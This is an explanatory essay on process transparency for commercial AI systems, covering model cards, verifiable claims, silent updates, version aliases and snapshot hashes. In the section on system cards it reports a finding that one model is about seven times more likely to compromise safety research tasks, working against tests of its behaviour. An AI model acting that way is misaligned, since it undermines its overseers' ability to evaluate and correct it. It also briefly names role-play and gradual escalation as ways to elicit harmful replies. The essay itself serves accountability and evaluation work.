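# Process transparency for outsiders: cheap, checkable disclosures about how an AI system works

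## What is process transparency, and what makes a disclosure cheap and checkable?

Process transparency is disclosure about how a developer builds, trains, runs and changes an AI system, and how that system reaches its outputs. It differs from reporting test scores, which measure how well the system did on a set of tasks. Outsiders are people who do not work for the developer, such as users, customers, researchers, journalists, auditors and regulators. They learn most of what they know about commercial AI from documents that the developer writes at release, such as the model card, a report on a model's uses, tests and risks. Those documents describe a system at one moment, but customers may keep using it for months.

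Hospitals are among those customers. In the trade magazine *24x7*, Alyx Arnett describes health systems that have built their own chatbots for documentation, messaging and parts of decision support. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most AI tools now used in radiology lack robust performance monitoring.

A study by researchers at Seoul National University Hospital illustrates the difficulty. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether ten AI models stick to a correct reading of a chest X-ray when a misleading report or note comes with the image. The researchers ran seven of the models on their own machine and reached the other three (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash) over the internet in May 2026. In one run, GPT-5.5 got 56 of 73 cases wrong when the image came with a misleading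 preliminary note, although it had read all 73 correctly from the image alone.

Suppose a hospital chose one of the three commercial models based on the spring figures and wants to know in October whether it is still using the same system. The researchers had requested each model by what they took to be an alias, a name such as "gpt-5.5" that a provider can point to a new version. None of the three services returned an identifier for a snapshot, or fixed version. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the 73 cases again with the same instructions, 5 answers changed among the cases with a misleading earlier report and 8 among those with a misleading note. A change to the system could explain the differences, but so could ordinary variation between runs, even though the researchers had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. Lee and colleagues do not assume the service stayed the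 same, and the hospital has no better grounds for assuming it did.

The hospital wants to know what the provider did to its service between May and October, which is a question about process. Asking why a misleading note changes the model's output is a question about the model's logic. *AI in Financial Services* (Ostmann and Dorobantu, 2021), a report from the Alan Turing Institute for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, calls these two kinds of openness process transparency and system transparency. System transparency is access to information about a system's logic: which inputs it uses, how it turns them into outputs, and what it would take to get a given output. Process transparency is access to information about design, development and deployment, such as how a firm manages its data, tests performance and trains the staff who use the system.

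Ostmann and Dorobantu use the example of a credit score, Y = 200 + 0.5X, where X is a person's weekly income in pounds. An applicant who knows the formula can answer every question about its logic. It uses one input, halves it and adds 200, so an applicant who needs a score of 600 must earn £800 a week. But the applicant still wouldn't know whether the bank had the right income on file, who tested the formula, or whether the bank replaced it last month. Ostmann and Dorobantu count all three as process questions. With complex models, the formula doesn't help with questions about logic either, because even an expert cannot tell from it how inputs become outputs.

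From here on, "process transparency" covers both a system's logic and the process behind it, as far as outsiders can check them. The two are hard to separate in language models. A model's written reasoning is evidence about its logic, and whether the developer trained the model to tidy up that writing is a fact about process. PyKale's *Process transparency*, a web summary of the Turing chapter, also sorts process information by level: the substance of what a firm did (datasets, code, test results), the procedures it followed, its governance arrangements, and its adherence to norms and standards. Cheap disclosures are mostly at the level of substance. A version identifier or a test result is either right or wrong, which is less often true of an account of a company's governance.

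### The parts of a served model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets their values. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a study that gave the weights of small networks to Claude Opus 5.5 as text, includes a network with 13,586 weights. It takes in 128 numbers, turns them into 64, turns those into another 64, and puts out 18. Each of these stages is a layer, which multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and, in most layers, applies a simple function to the sums. One run from input to output is a forward pass. The two sets of 64 numbers in the middle are activations, which change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The open models in the Seoul study have billions of weights. The companies behind the three commercial models do not publish the number.

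Language models work on tokens, which are small chunks of text. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. Numbers take more tokens than words do. The 13,586 weights, written out to three decimals, took about 62,900 tokens, or 4.63 per weight. A forward pass through a language model produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a long answer takes thousands of passes.

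Chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. Every token it writes becomes input to later passes, so the model can write down intermediate results and use them later, much as a person does in long division. Outsiders do not always get to see this text. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, the service returned Claude's thinking only as a summary, so every quotation of the model's reasoning in the study comes from a summary or a final answer.

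Developers first train a language model to predict text. Many then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a variant that scores attempts by objectively verifiable criteria, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct.

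Customers always use a model's weights through a larger system. Their software sends text to the provider and gets a reply through an API (application programming interface). The provider or the customer's own developer may precede the user's text with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user typically does not see. A safety classifier, usually a separate, smaller model, screens requests or replies and can block them. If a provider runs several models under one name, a router chooses which one handles each request. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that a provider can change any of these parts, or the weights themselves, without changing the public name.

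### Three tests for a disclosure

The aim of letting outsiders check what AI developers tell them owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but the principles were not binding, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a company followed them. The paper observes that airline passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, norms, technologies and institutions behind it, not because of its maker's publicity about safety. It therefore recommends that AI developers make verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements on which evidence and arguments can bear.

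Brundage and colleagues give three reasons for making claims about AI verifiable. First, people affected by AI should be able to check what developers tell them, to lower the risk of harm. Second, governments and users can ask more of developers once claims can be verified. Third, a company that cannot see whether its rivals are cutting corners on safety has a motive to cut its own. The group recommended ten mechanisms, some institutional (outside audits, sharing of incidents), some in software (audit trails) and some in hardware (secure chips). OpenAI, where Brundage and several of his co-authors worked, said it would look to adopt several of them. Together they made up a programme of work, parts of which were expensive, such as public funding for academic computing. The group also granted that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification achieves little unless public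 bodies act on it.

Three tests cut this programme down to what a developer could disclose now and go on disclosing.

A disclosure is cheap if the developer already has the information or can compute it quickly. A provider that keeps ordinary records knows which version it is serving, so it can name the version with almost no effort. A thorough outside audit, by contrast, takes skilled people weeks or months, and Brundage and colleagues left open who should pay for it. "Cheap" here refers only to effort. A competitor may still learn something from a disclosure that takes a minute to write, but that is a separate objection.

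A disclosure is checkable if someone other than its author can test it by a stated procedure that could show it to be false. This is somewhat stricter than the 2020 definition, which asks for evidence and arguments but not for a procedure. The sample claims that Brundage and colleagues list include a promise to act in line with society's interests, and it is hard to imagine a test it would fail. A claim such as "This name has pointed to the same snapshot since 1 May" is either true or false, so one can at least ask what test would settle it.

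A disclosure is repeatable if it uses the same method on a fixed schedule and gives results that a reader can compare. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, concludes that standard, regular disclosure does more for accountability than letting companies choose what to release and when. It gives Meta as an example. The model card for LLaMA listed the training data by source, including 67% from a filtered web crawl and 4.5% from the code site GitHub, but for LLaMA 2 the company mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. A reader comparing the two cannot tell how much of the difference comes from changes in the data and how much from Meta being less willing to describe it.

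A disclosure that passes one of these tests may still fail another. For example, a quarterly statement that a model "remains safe" would be cheap and regular, but nobody could refute it.

### Five grades of checking

How firmly an outsider can check a claim depends on what they can access. Support for a claim can be sorted into five grades: bare assertion, consistency with other public facts, replication by an outsider, confirmation by a third party with private access, and cryptographic or hardware proof.

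The model name in an API reply is a bare assertion. The provider fills it in, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public mechanism that ties the name to the weights, system prompt and classifier actually in use. In the Seoul study, Lee and colleagues recorded "claude-opus-4-7" as an alias, but according to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic documents its model names from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards as fixed snapshots. If the documentation is right, the Seoul group had a fixed version of Claude but could not have learned this from the replies. Bare assertions are still useful when they are specific and dated, because they put the developer on record and later evidence can show them to be wrong.

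Other public facts sometimes limit what a developer can truthfully report. Brundage and colleagues note that computing chips perform a finite, known number of operations per second, and people can count the chips. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on 10,000 chips that can each perform at most 10^15 operations per second. Multiplying the three figures gives a ceiling of about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. If the developer reports 10^27, nearly thirteen times the ceiling, something is wrong. A report of 5 × 10^25 is consistent with the facts but could still be false, so this kind of check can refute a claim but is weak at confirming one.

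The Seoul researchers used repetition to check their 73 cases. This works best when the outsider has a copy of the model. Anyone can download the same files for the seven open models and set the software to always pick the most probable token. The researchers needed only about ten hours of computing for all seven, on a single machine with four graphics cards. With a commercial service, the outsider can repeat the questions but can't hold the system fixed, so a rerun can detect a difference but not its cause. Running the questions several times in May would have shown how many of the 73 answers change when nothing else does.

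A third party with private access can look at the cause. Brundage and colleagues proposed auditors who see, under secure conditions, material that a company has fair reason to withhold from the public, such as trade secrets and personal data. An auditor could compare a provider's deployment records for May and October and tell the hospital whether the weights, the system prompt or the classifier had changed, without publishing any of them. The hospital would then be trusting the auditor instead of the provider, and would need to know who pays the auditor and what the auditor would lose by being wrong. Brundage and colleagues also list internal audits whose results the company later publishes, but however careful the work, an outsider would still have only the company's word for those results.

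Cryptographic proof removes some of the need for trust. A hash is a short code calculated from a file by a standard method, and changing even one character of the file in practice gives a different code. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available. According to Abraham and Bucknall, an evaluator who records the hash in May can verify in October that the model on offer is bit for bit the same. However, the hash only identifies a file. Proving that the host's machine loaded that file for a particular request requires something like attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware about which program and data it ran. A system prompt or classifier outside the file could also change without affecting the hash. Nor does a matching hash show that the model is good. A hospital that found a match in October would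 have the same model as in May, including any weakness in handling misleading notes.

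## What do model cards leave outsiders unable to check?

The model card began as a short form for describing a trained model to outsiders. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it because people often discovered a model's faults only after they had started using it. One of the paper's examples was face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

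Mitchell and colleagues wanted every released model to come with a one- to two-page record containing nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They wanted results for each group of people as well as overall, because an average can hide a failure. For example, a model that recognises 77% of faces from a group that makes up a tenth of the test set, and 97% of all other faces, still has an overall accuracy of 95%.

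The model card template included a field for the model's version and how it differed from earlier ones, so that users could match a known bug to the right version. But Mitchell and colleagues let companies keep proprietary training techniques private and accepted that describing the training data might not be possible in practice.

### From two pages to a technical report

Many developers publish model cards, but they fill them in unevenly. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers the 32,111 models that had cards in October 2022 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The cards averaged 191 words. About 74% had something on training, but only 17% covered limitations and 15% covered evaluation. Effort was probably not the main obstacle, because one of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation,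 and each took about 40 minutes.

By January 2026, 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on the site had cards, and 376 had safety-specific fields, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). How much a card contained depended mainly on which company wrote it and had almost no relation to the model's number of downloads.

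The 2018 template had a place for ethical considerations but, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. The companies behind the leading commercial models now fill that gap with system cards, which are much longer technical accounts of capabilities, safety tests, limitations and safeguards. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an article on a personal website about eight release documents from four companies, argues that these documents are no longer minor supplements to technical papers. Companies now use them to account publicly for a model, even when the evidence that mattered most to the decision to release it stays inside the company.

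System cards do contain information that outsiders would struggle to find elsewhere, some of it unflattering to the company. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that the new card includes a finding by the UK government's AI safety institute that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which means working against attempts to test its behaviour. Simula also credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with others and about contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data.

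They criticise the card for placing unfavourable safety results without emphasis beneath a reassuring headline, and they report that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination. They also point out that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others need a very large computing budget or a configuration that the public API does not offer. Simula describes similar practices across the industry.

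### How many claims can an outsider check?

Two small workshop studies have tried to measure how much outsiders can't check. One of them, Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, examined whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. Using his own six-field rubric, he rated 21% of the claims directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or outsiders had no access to the setting in which the developer ran the test.

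Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, analysed 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. She used a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy and rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported, about 42% as in between and 20.1% as unsubstantiated. Safety claims were less well supported than the full set, with 26.3% rated well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

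The 21% and 38% results measure different things. Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could validate a claim, while Mahule asked how well the documents supported it. A claim can come with a table of results and a clear explanation even when an outsider can't rerun the test behind it. The documents also differ, since Mahule's include reports by people who had not built the models.

Neither figure is precise. If Chaudhury's 61 claims were a random sample, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 13% to 33% around his estimate. Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8%, which she calculated by repeatedly resampling her 412 claims. Her method accounts for chance in which claims she collected, but not for the possibility that another reader using the same scale would have scored them differently.

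*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) supports the complaint about incomplete test descriptions with a much larger count. It collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked each for the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary test, that minimum was only the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and the maximum length of the reply. For agentic tests, in which a model works through a task over many steps, it also included the testing software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

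At least one of these items was missing for 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. In those cases, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, compared with 0.0% for developers. The comparison is small, and the database may omit settings that developers gave in footnotes, but a reader who wanted to rerun a test would still have to find those footnotes.

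Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party, so readers can seldom compare two independent results. In most cases that party was not the developer. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. That threshold does not account for ordinary variation between runs, and without the settings a reader cannot tell whether chance, a different setup or a mistake caused a difference.

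Even the name of a benchmark can leave a claim unclear. The database includes a claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. That score, reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis, is the model's accuracy on an advanced portion of MATH-500, one of several tests in the MATH family. Someone who ran a different part of MATH could get a different score without disproving the original.

### What companies leave out altogether

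These counts cover only claims that somebody made. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) listed 100 things an outsider might want to know and gave each of 13 companies one point for every item it disclosed. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The index is better evidence that transparency was low in 2025 than that it had fallen by 17 points since 2024, because the two years' scores are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point with a loose description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised. The group of companies also changed, and only 7 sent in their own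 reports, down from 14. Some of the decline was real, however. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, where they earned 15% of the available points on average. The next lowest areas were how people use the models (25%), the computing power behind them (26%) and their impact after release (29%).

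Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and of those four, only IBM made a risk evaluation reproducible.

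A company earns a point in the index for disclosing something, whether or not the disclosure is true. This matters most for training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading data disclosures, and that serious technical barriers still make it hard to verify disclosures through access to the model. A company could therefore raise its score in its weakest area without giving outsiders anything they could test.

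### Should disclosure wait for a release?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that tying disclosure to model releases has large drawbacks. He grants that it is convenient, because companies already test models before release and write up the results. They also publish a card when they release a model, so adding a section to it is an obvious way to disclose more.

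One problem with letting a document hold up a model's launch is that managers will press staff to finish it on time, even if the quality suffers. AI companies are often in a great rush to release, and the process is complicated. Greenblatt expects safety researchers would spend their time inefficiently under this pressure and produce poor disclosures.

Greenblatt's other objection is that most of the risk from AI probably comes from companies' internal use of their own models. By the time a model is released, staff have very likely been using it, and a thief could already have stolen it. A rule that applies only at release comes too late for those risks and may lead people to think a model is safe until then. It also misses any model the company keeps to itself, which would matter most if internal models became far more capable than public ones, for instance because AI systems had sped up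 the company's own research.

Greenblatt would prefer quarterly reports or, failing that, a deadline of perhaps a month after each release. The quarterly report could also cover any internal model that is clearly more capable than the public ones and that staff have used for longer than a set period. To reduce the burden on companies, he would allow a delay before publication and might apply the rule only above some level of capability. He does not want to require disclosure as soon as a company starts using a model internally, because that would make the rush worse, complicate the rules, and make companies resist describing products they had not announced.

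Under a quarterly schedule, a new model could be in use for weeks before a report covered it. Until then, readers would have to rely on the last report, about an earlier model, as evidence about the new one. Greenblatt accepts this as long as progress is gradual and safety measures have some margin. Ideally, those measures would be good enough for any model the company might plausibly train in the next six months. If progress became much faster, the margin would disappear and reports would have to come more often.

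The Transparency Index gives some support to both sides. Companies scored 69% on information about the release itself, and all 13 published terms of use and a change log, so they do write documents when there is an established routine for it. They scored far lower on usage and impact, which nobody can measure until people are using the model and which a card finished on launch day therefore cannot contain. Commercial secrecy could also explain part of the difference, so the scores do not show that timing is the cause.

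Customers have a good reason to want some information at release. Test results published in July are of little use to a hospital choosing a model in May if it has already signed the contract. Greenblatt predicts that haste will lower the quality of model cards, but he does not compare rushed cards with unhurried ones. His argument applies much less to small facts such as the version, the settings and the date of a test, which a developer can copy from its records. Judging whether the model could help someone build a weapon takes much longer, and a deadline could easily make that judgement worse. It seems sensible to publish the small facts with the model and the long assessments on a regular schedule that includes internal models.

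### Rewriting a claim

Chae and colleagues found disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" in safety sections. No test could refute this one, because harm would still be possible after a thousand harmless replies. Chae and colleagues object that such disclaimers include no test procedure, no observed failures and no account of the conditions under which safety gets worse.

A developer that had tested its model could write something like this instead (the model, the files and the numbers are invented):

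> On 1 October 2026 we sent the 400 requests in the public file harm-requests-v2 to the snapshot example-model-2026-09-15 five times. We used no system prompt, a temperature of 1, a limit of 1,000 tokens per reply and the standard safety classifier. Our public grading program, version 1.3, marked 34, 31, 37, 33 and 35 replies as harmful, an average of 8.5%. Another run should give between 17 and 51 replies marked as harmful.

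An outsider now knows which model to call, what to send it and how to count the replies. The settings matter because a higher temperature or a missing classifier could change the result. The five runs show how much results ordinarily vary, and the date shows when the claim was true. EvalEval, the coalition behind *Evaluation Cards*, recommends a similar list in its guide for developers: the testing software and its version, the prompts, the settings, the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's chance choices) and a link to the code.

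The range at the end makes it possible to refute the claim. If each of the 400 replies had an independent 8.5% chance of being harmful, the count would have a standard deviation across runs of √(400 × 0.085 × 0.915), or about 5.6. Three standard deviations either side of 34 gives 17 to 51. A count of 36 harmful replies would support the claim, while a count of 60 would give an outsider good reason to think that the developer had made a mistake or that the system had changed since 1 October. The count could not show which, and a snapshot name alone does not prove that the provider is still serving the model it tested.

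Checking the claim takes little compute, since one run produces at most 400,000 tokens of replies. But the new claim is much narrower than the old one because it covers only 400 requests. The model might behave worse if a user wrapped a request in a role-play or worked up to it over a long conversation, two tactics that Chae and colleagues mention. Publishing the file could also give bad actors a list of requests that work, and if later models were trained on the file, their scores on it would mean little. The developer could instead keep the file private, publish its hash and let an independent evaluator repeat the test, as long as the developer stated in the claim that readers were relying on the evaluator.

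## Can an outsider tell whether the system being served is the one that was evaluated?

An outsider currently can't tell whether a large commercial service is running the system that was evaluated. A published test result is a guide to a service only if the system now answering requests is the one the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall call a checkable link between the tested system and the one being served a chain of custody, the legal term for the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. They looked for such a link at nine companies that sell access to their own models and found no complete one.

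A silent update makes the system being served differ from the one that was evaluated without outsiders noticing. Abraham and Bucknall define it as a change that materially affects how a system behaves towards users, made without a disclosure tying the change to a named version and a date. An unannounced switch to a stricter safety classifier is therefore silent even if the weights stay the same, while releasing a new model with a new name and a release note is not, however different it is from the old one.

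### Where a service can change

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes into three layers. One is the model layer, which consists of the weights. A provider can train the model further, replace it with a smaller model trained to imitate it (distillation), or store the weights less precisely to save memory (quantization). All of these can alter the answers.

The system layer is everything the provider puts around the weights. It includes the system prompt, the classifiers, the router, the documents a system searches before answering, the tools it can use, the computing it may use for a reply, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. A bug at OpenAI shows how much this layer can matter. The company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), it fixed a bug in image encoding that had made both models worse at understanding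 images, but it kept the same model names. If a hospital had tested GPT-6 Sol on chest X-rays on 23 September, the results would have been a poor guide to the service on the 26th. The update wasn't silent, though, because OpenAI published the date and the models affected, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

The surface layer is the product through which people reach the model. A provider's chatbot may run a different version from its API, or the same version with different instructions and filters, and the provider may switch models mid-conversation. Seven of the nine companies had both a chatbot and an API, and none of them disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running. A regulator who tests the chatbot therefore learns little for certain about the API that a hospital has built into its software.

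Customers can also get many models from a host, a company that runs other developers' models on its own machines. Microsoft's Azure by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's own API does not do. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's service listed the model until 10 September. In September 2025, Anthropic assured customers that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform. Outsiders cannot check this, and a host could apply a different filter even if the weights were identical.

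### Names that move

The model behind a service can change substantially while customers keep using the same name for it. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten upgrades to the model behind the alias deepseek-chat between 17 May 2024 and 1 December 2025, moving it from the V2 series through V2.5, V3 and V3.1 to V3.2. By the company's own figures, the upgrade of 24 March 2025 raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. In September 2025 the model changed on the 22nd and again on the 29th, so a test run on the 22nd was out of date within a week.

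This case, which Abraham and Bucknall emphasize, shows only that the model behind an alias can change. DeepSeek dated each of the ten changes and named the new version, so none was a silent update by their definition. A customer who had noted the date of a test could look up which model it covered.

A version number in the name does not guarantee that the model behind it stays the same either. In April 2026 DeepSeek introduced the name deepseek-v4-flash. On 31 July it replaced the preview model behind that name with one of the same architecture and size that had gone through new post-training, the training that follows text prediction. In September it retired V4 Flash and began temporarily sending requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture.

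OpenAI recorded updates to the snapshot behind its alias chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, but did not identify the new snapshot in any of the four entries. Customers could therefore see when the model had changed but not which version they were now using. OpenAI recommends other models for software in regular use.

OpenAI explains on its model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that snapshots let customers lock in a version, but the only identifier it lists is gpt-6-astra, which has no date. Customers can't tell from that name whether the version behind it will change. OpenAI labels it the default snapshot, so it may well intend the name to stay fixed, in which case it is as good as a dated one.

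Anthropic is more explicit, promising in *Model IDs and versioning* that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier. It also warns that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each token) can change under the same identifier and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A customer who notices an unexpected difference should suspect such an update first. So even this unusually clear promise covers little beyond the model itself. The general warning about classifiers doesn't disclose any particular change, so one that mattered to users would still be silent unless Anthropic announced it.

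Fixed identifiers also help only people who see them. Anthropic released two snapshots under the public name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated June and October 2024. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reports in *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* that many developers began calling the second one Claude 3.6 because it performed so much better. The group complains that Anthropic published the improved scores without detailing the changes behind them.

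### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall wrote a 29-question scorecard to compare companies. The questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, the retirement of old models, the link between safety evaluations and versions, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. Some questions are worth more than one point, and the maximum score is 37. The scorecard covers nine providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Four further questions apply to seven hosting platforms: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

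The evidence came from public documents and ordinary API access, and included archived pages from up to a year earlier. When every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting the result. One author did all the scoring. The other then audited the evidence behind the scores but did not rescore the companies, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree.

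The providers averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI earned the most points, 23. Cohere earned 22 but had a slightly higher percentage because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. Meta came last with 8. Its API was in preview or behind a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the researchers could inspect. They stress that a low score means they could not observe disclosure and is not evidence of misconduct.

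The totals are less informative than the answers to a few individual questions:

| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names in the API that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Published safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented identifier that customers can pin to one version | 5 of 9 |
| A public table showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
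| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for an outsider to get from an API reply to the matching evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |

Most of the companies on the scorecard publish safety figures, and six compare one version with the next, which suggests that the zeros don't reflect a lack of serious testing. But outsiders lack the information that would connect those figures to the service. The changelogs that eight companies keep don't supply it. They record launches and prices more reliably than changes to existing models, and only two flag changes that matter for safety.

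### Following the chain for GPT-5

Abraham and Bucknall examine GPT-5, one of the best documented models in their sample. An auditor who finds a safety score in OpenAI's forty-page system card might want to know whether the score applies to the API.

The auditor first needs to know which model was scored. In the card, OpenAI refers to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which Abraham and Bucknall treat as families of models rather than fixed versions. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI does not state in the card which one it tested, so the auditor has to guess, perhaps by comparing dates.

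Even if the guess is right, the expected model name in the reply to the auditor's request is only OpenAI's assertion. Setting the temperature to zero, where a service allows it, would make repeated answers more alike, but it wouldn't keep the same snapshot in service.

The auditor might also ask what rules the model was supposed to follow. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, not to particular versions, so an outsider can't tell which revision governed the system when it was tested. Rerunning the evaluation could still provide some evidence, but OpenAI's terms restrict competitors' use of its service for benchmarking.

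Anthropic discloses more in its card for Claude Opus 4.7. It states that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by a fixed name. But some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the maximum is a cautious way to estimate risk, but those figures do not describe the model that customers get. Abraham and Bucknall therefore give Anthropic only partial credit for naming what it tested, and none for linking an API reply to the evaluation.

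That second judgement depends on what the link requires. Their definition requires only that an outsider can match a reply to the right evaluation using public information. By that definition, Anthropic comes close to passing for Opus 4.7, since the reply carries a fixed name and the card covers the model with that name. But when they explain the zero, they require a mechanism that verifies that the served system is identical to the evaluated one. No provider could meet that standard with documents alone. The result of 0 out of 9 therefore combines two failures. Most companies could fix the first by adding a line to a card, but fixing the second requires proof of which model ran, which is much harder.

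### Cheap repairs

The line in the card would give the full snapshot name next to each result. The developer would mark any figure that came from an internal version. Keeping the snapshot available for some time after a newer one appears would also help, because outsiders can't retest a withdrawn model.

A public alias table is nearly as easy. In October 2025, Anthropic published one that matched claude-opus-4-1, for example, to claude-opus-4-1-20250805, and told customers that it typically moved aliases within a week of a new release. The hospital couldn't use a table of current aliases to find out which model an alias pointed to last May, so the provider would have to keep the old rows and add the date each alias moved.

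The provider could keep a dated log of changes to the system layer's components. OpenAI's entry about image encoding is a good example because it gave the date, the models and kind of task affected, and what customers should do. An entry need not reveal the text of a system prompt or the rules of a classifier. A hospital that read "On 3 October we replaced the classifier that screens medical requests" (an invented example) would know to repeat its tests. People write these logs by hand and make mistakes. In its entry for 20 January 2025, DeepSeek introduced deepseek-reasoner as the name of its new model, R1, but then told customers to use that name to call V3, presumably by mistake.

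Hosts could label how they have quantized a model. Together AI already does this as part of its ordinary business, though it was the only one of the seven to do so. For example, it states that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a format that uses about four bits per weight. Groq serves the same model without disclosing its precision. If the two services give different answers, quantization is one possible reason, but a customer can look up the precision only for Together's version.

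The hashes that Replicate reports don't prove which file the machine loaded, so an outsider can't use them alone to verify that the served model is the evaluated one. Abraham and Bucknall, who found the strongest identifier at Replicate, accept the hashes as verification. Yet they discount the model name in an API reply because the provider asserts it, and Replicate asserts the hashes too.

The hash is still better than a name. A company can retrain a model and keep its name without saying anything untrue, as DeepSeek did with deepseek-v4-flash, but if it alters the file, reporting the old hash is a false statement. The other repairs work in much the same way. They leave an honest provider less room to be careless or vague, and they make a dishonest provider state a specific falsehood, which statistical tests on the model's outputs may then give evidence against.

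Even so, Replicate earned three points out of four, the same as five of the other six hosts. The remaining host, Fireworks AI, earned two. The scorecard gives the same credit for any fixed identifier as for a hash, so it is a poor guide to which host is easiest to check.

### When should a change count?

A provider that agreed to report changes would still have to decide which ones to report. Laws and codes often use words such as "material" or "substantial" without stating how large a change has to be. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to further training, and rewriting the system prompt uses no training compute.

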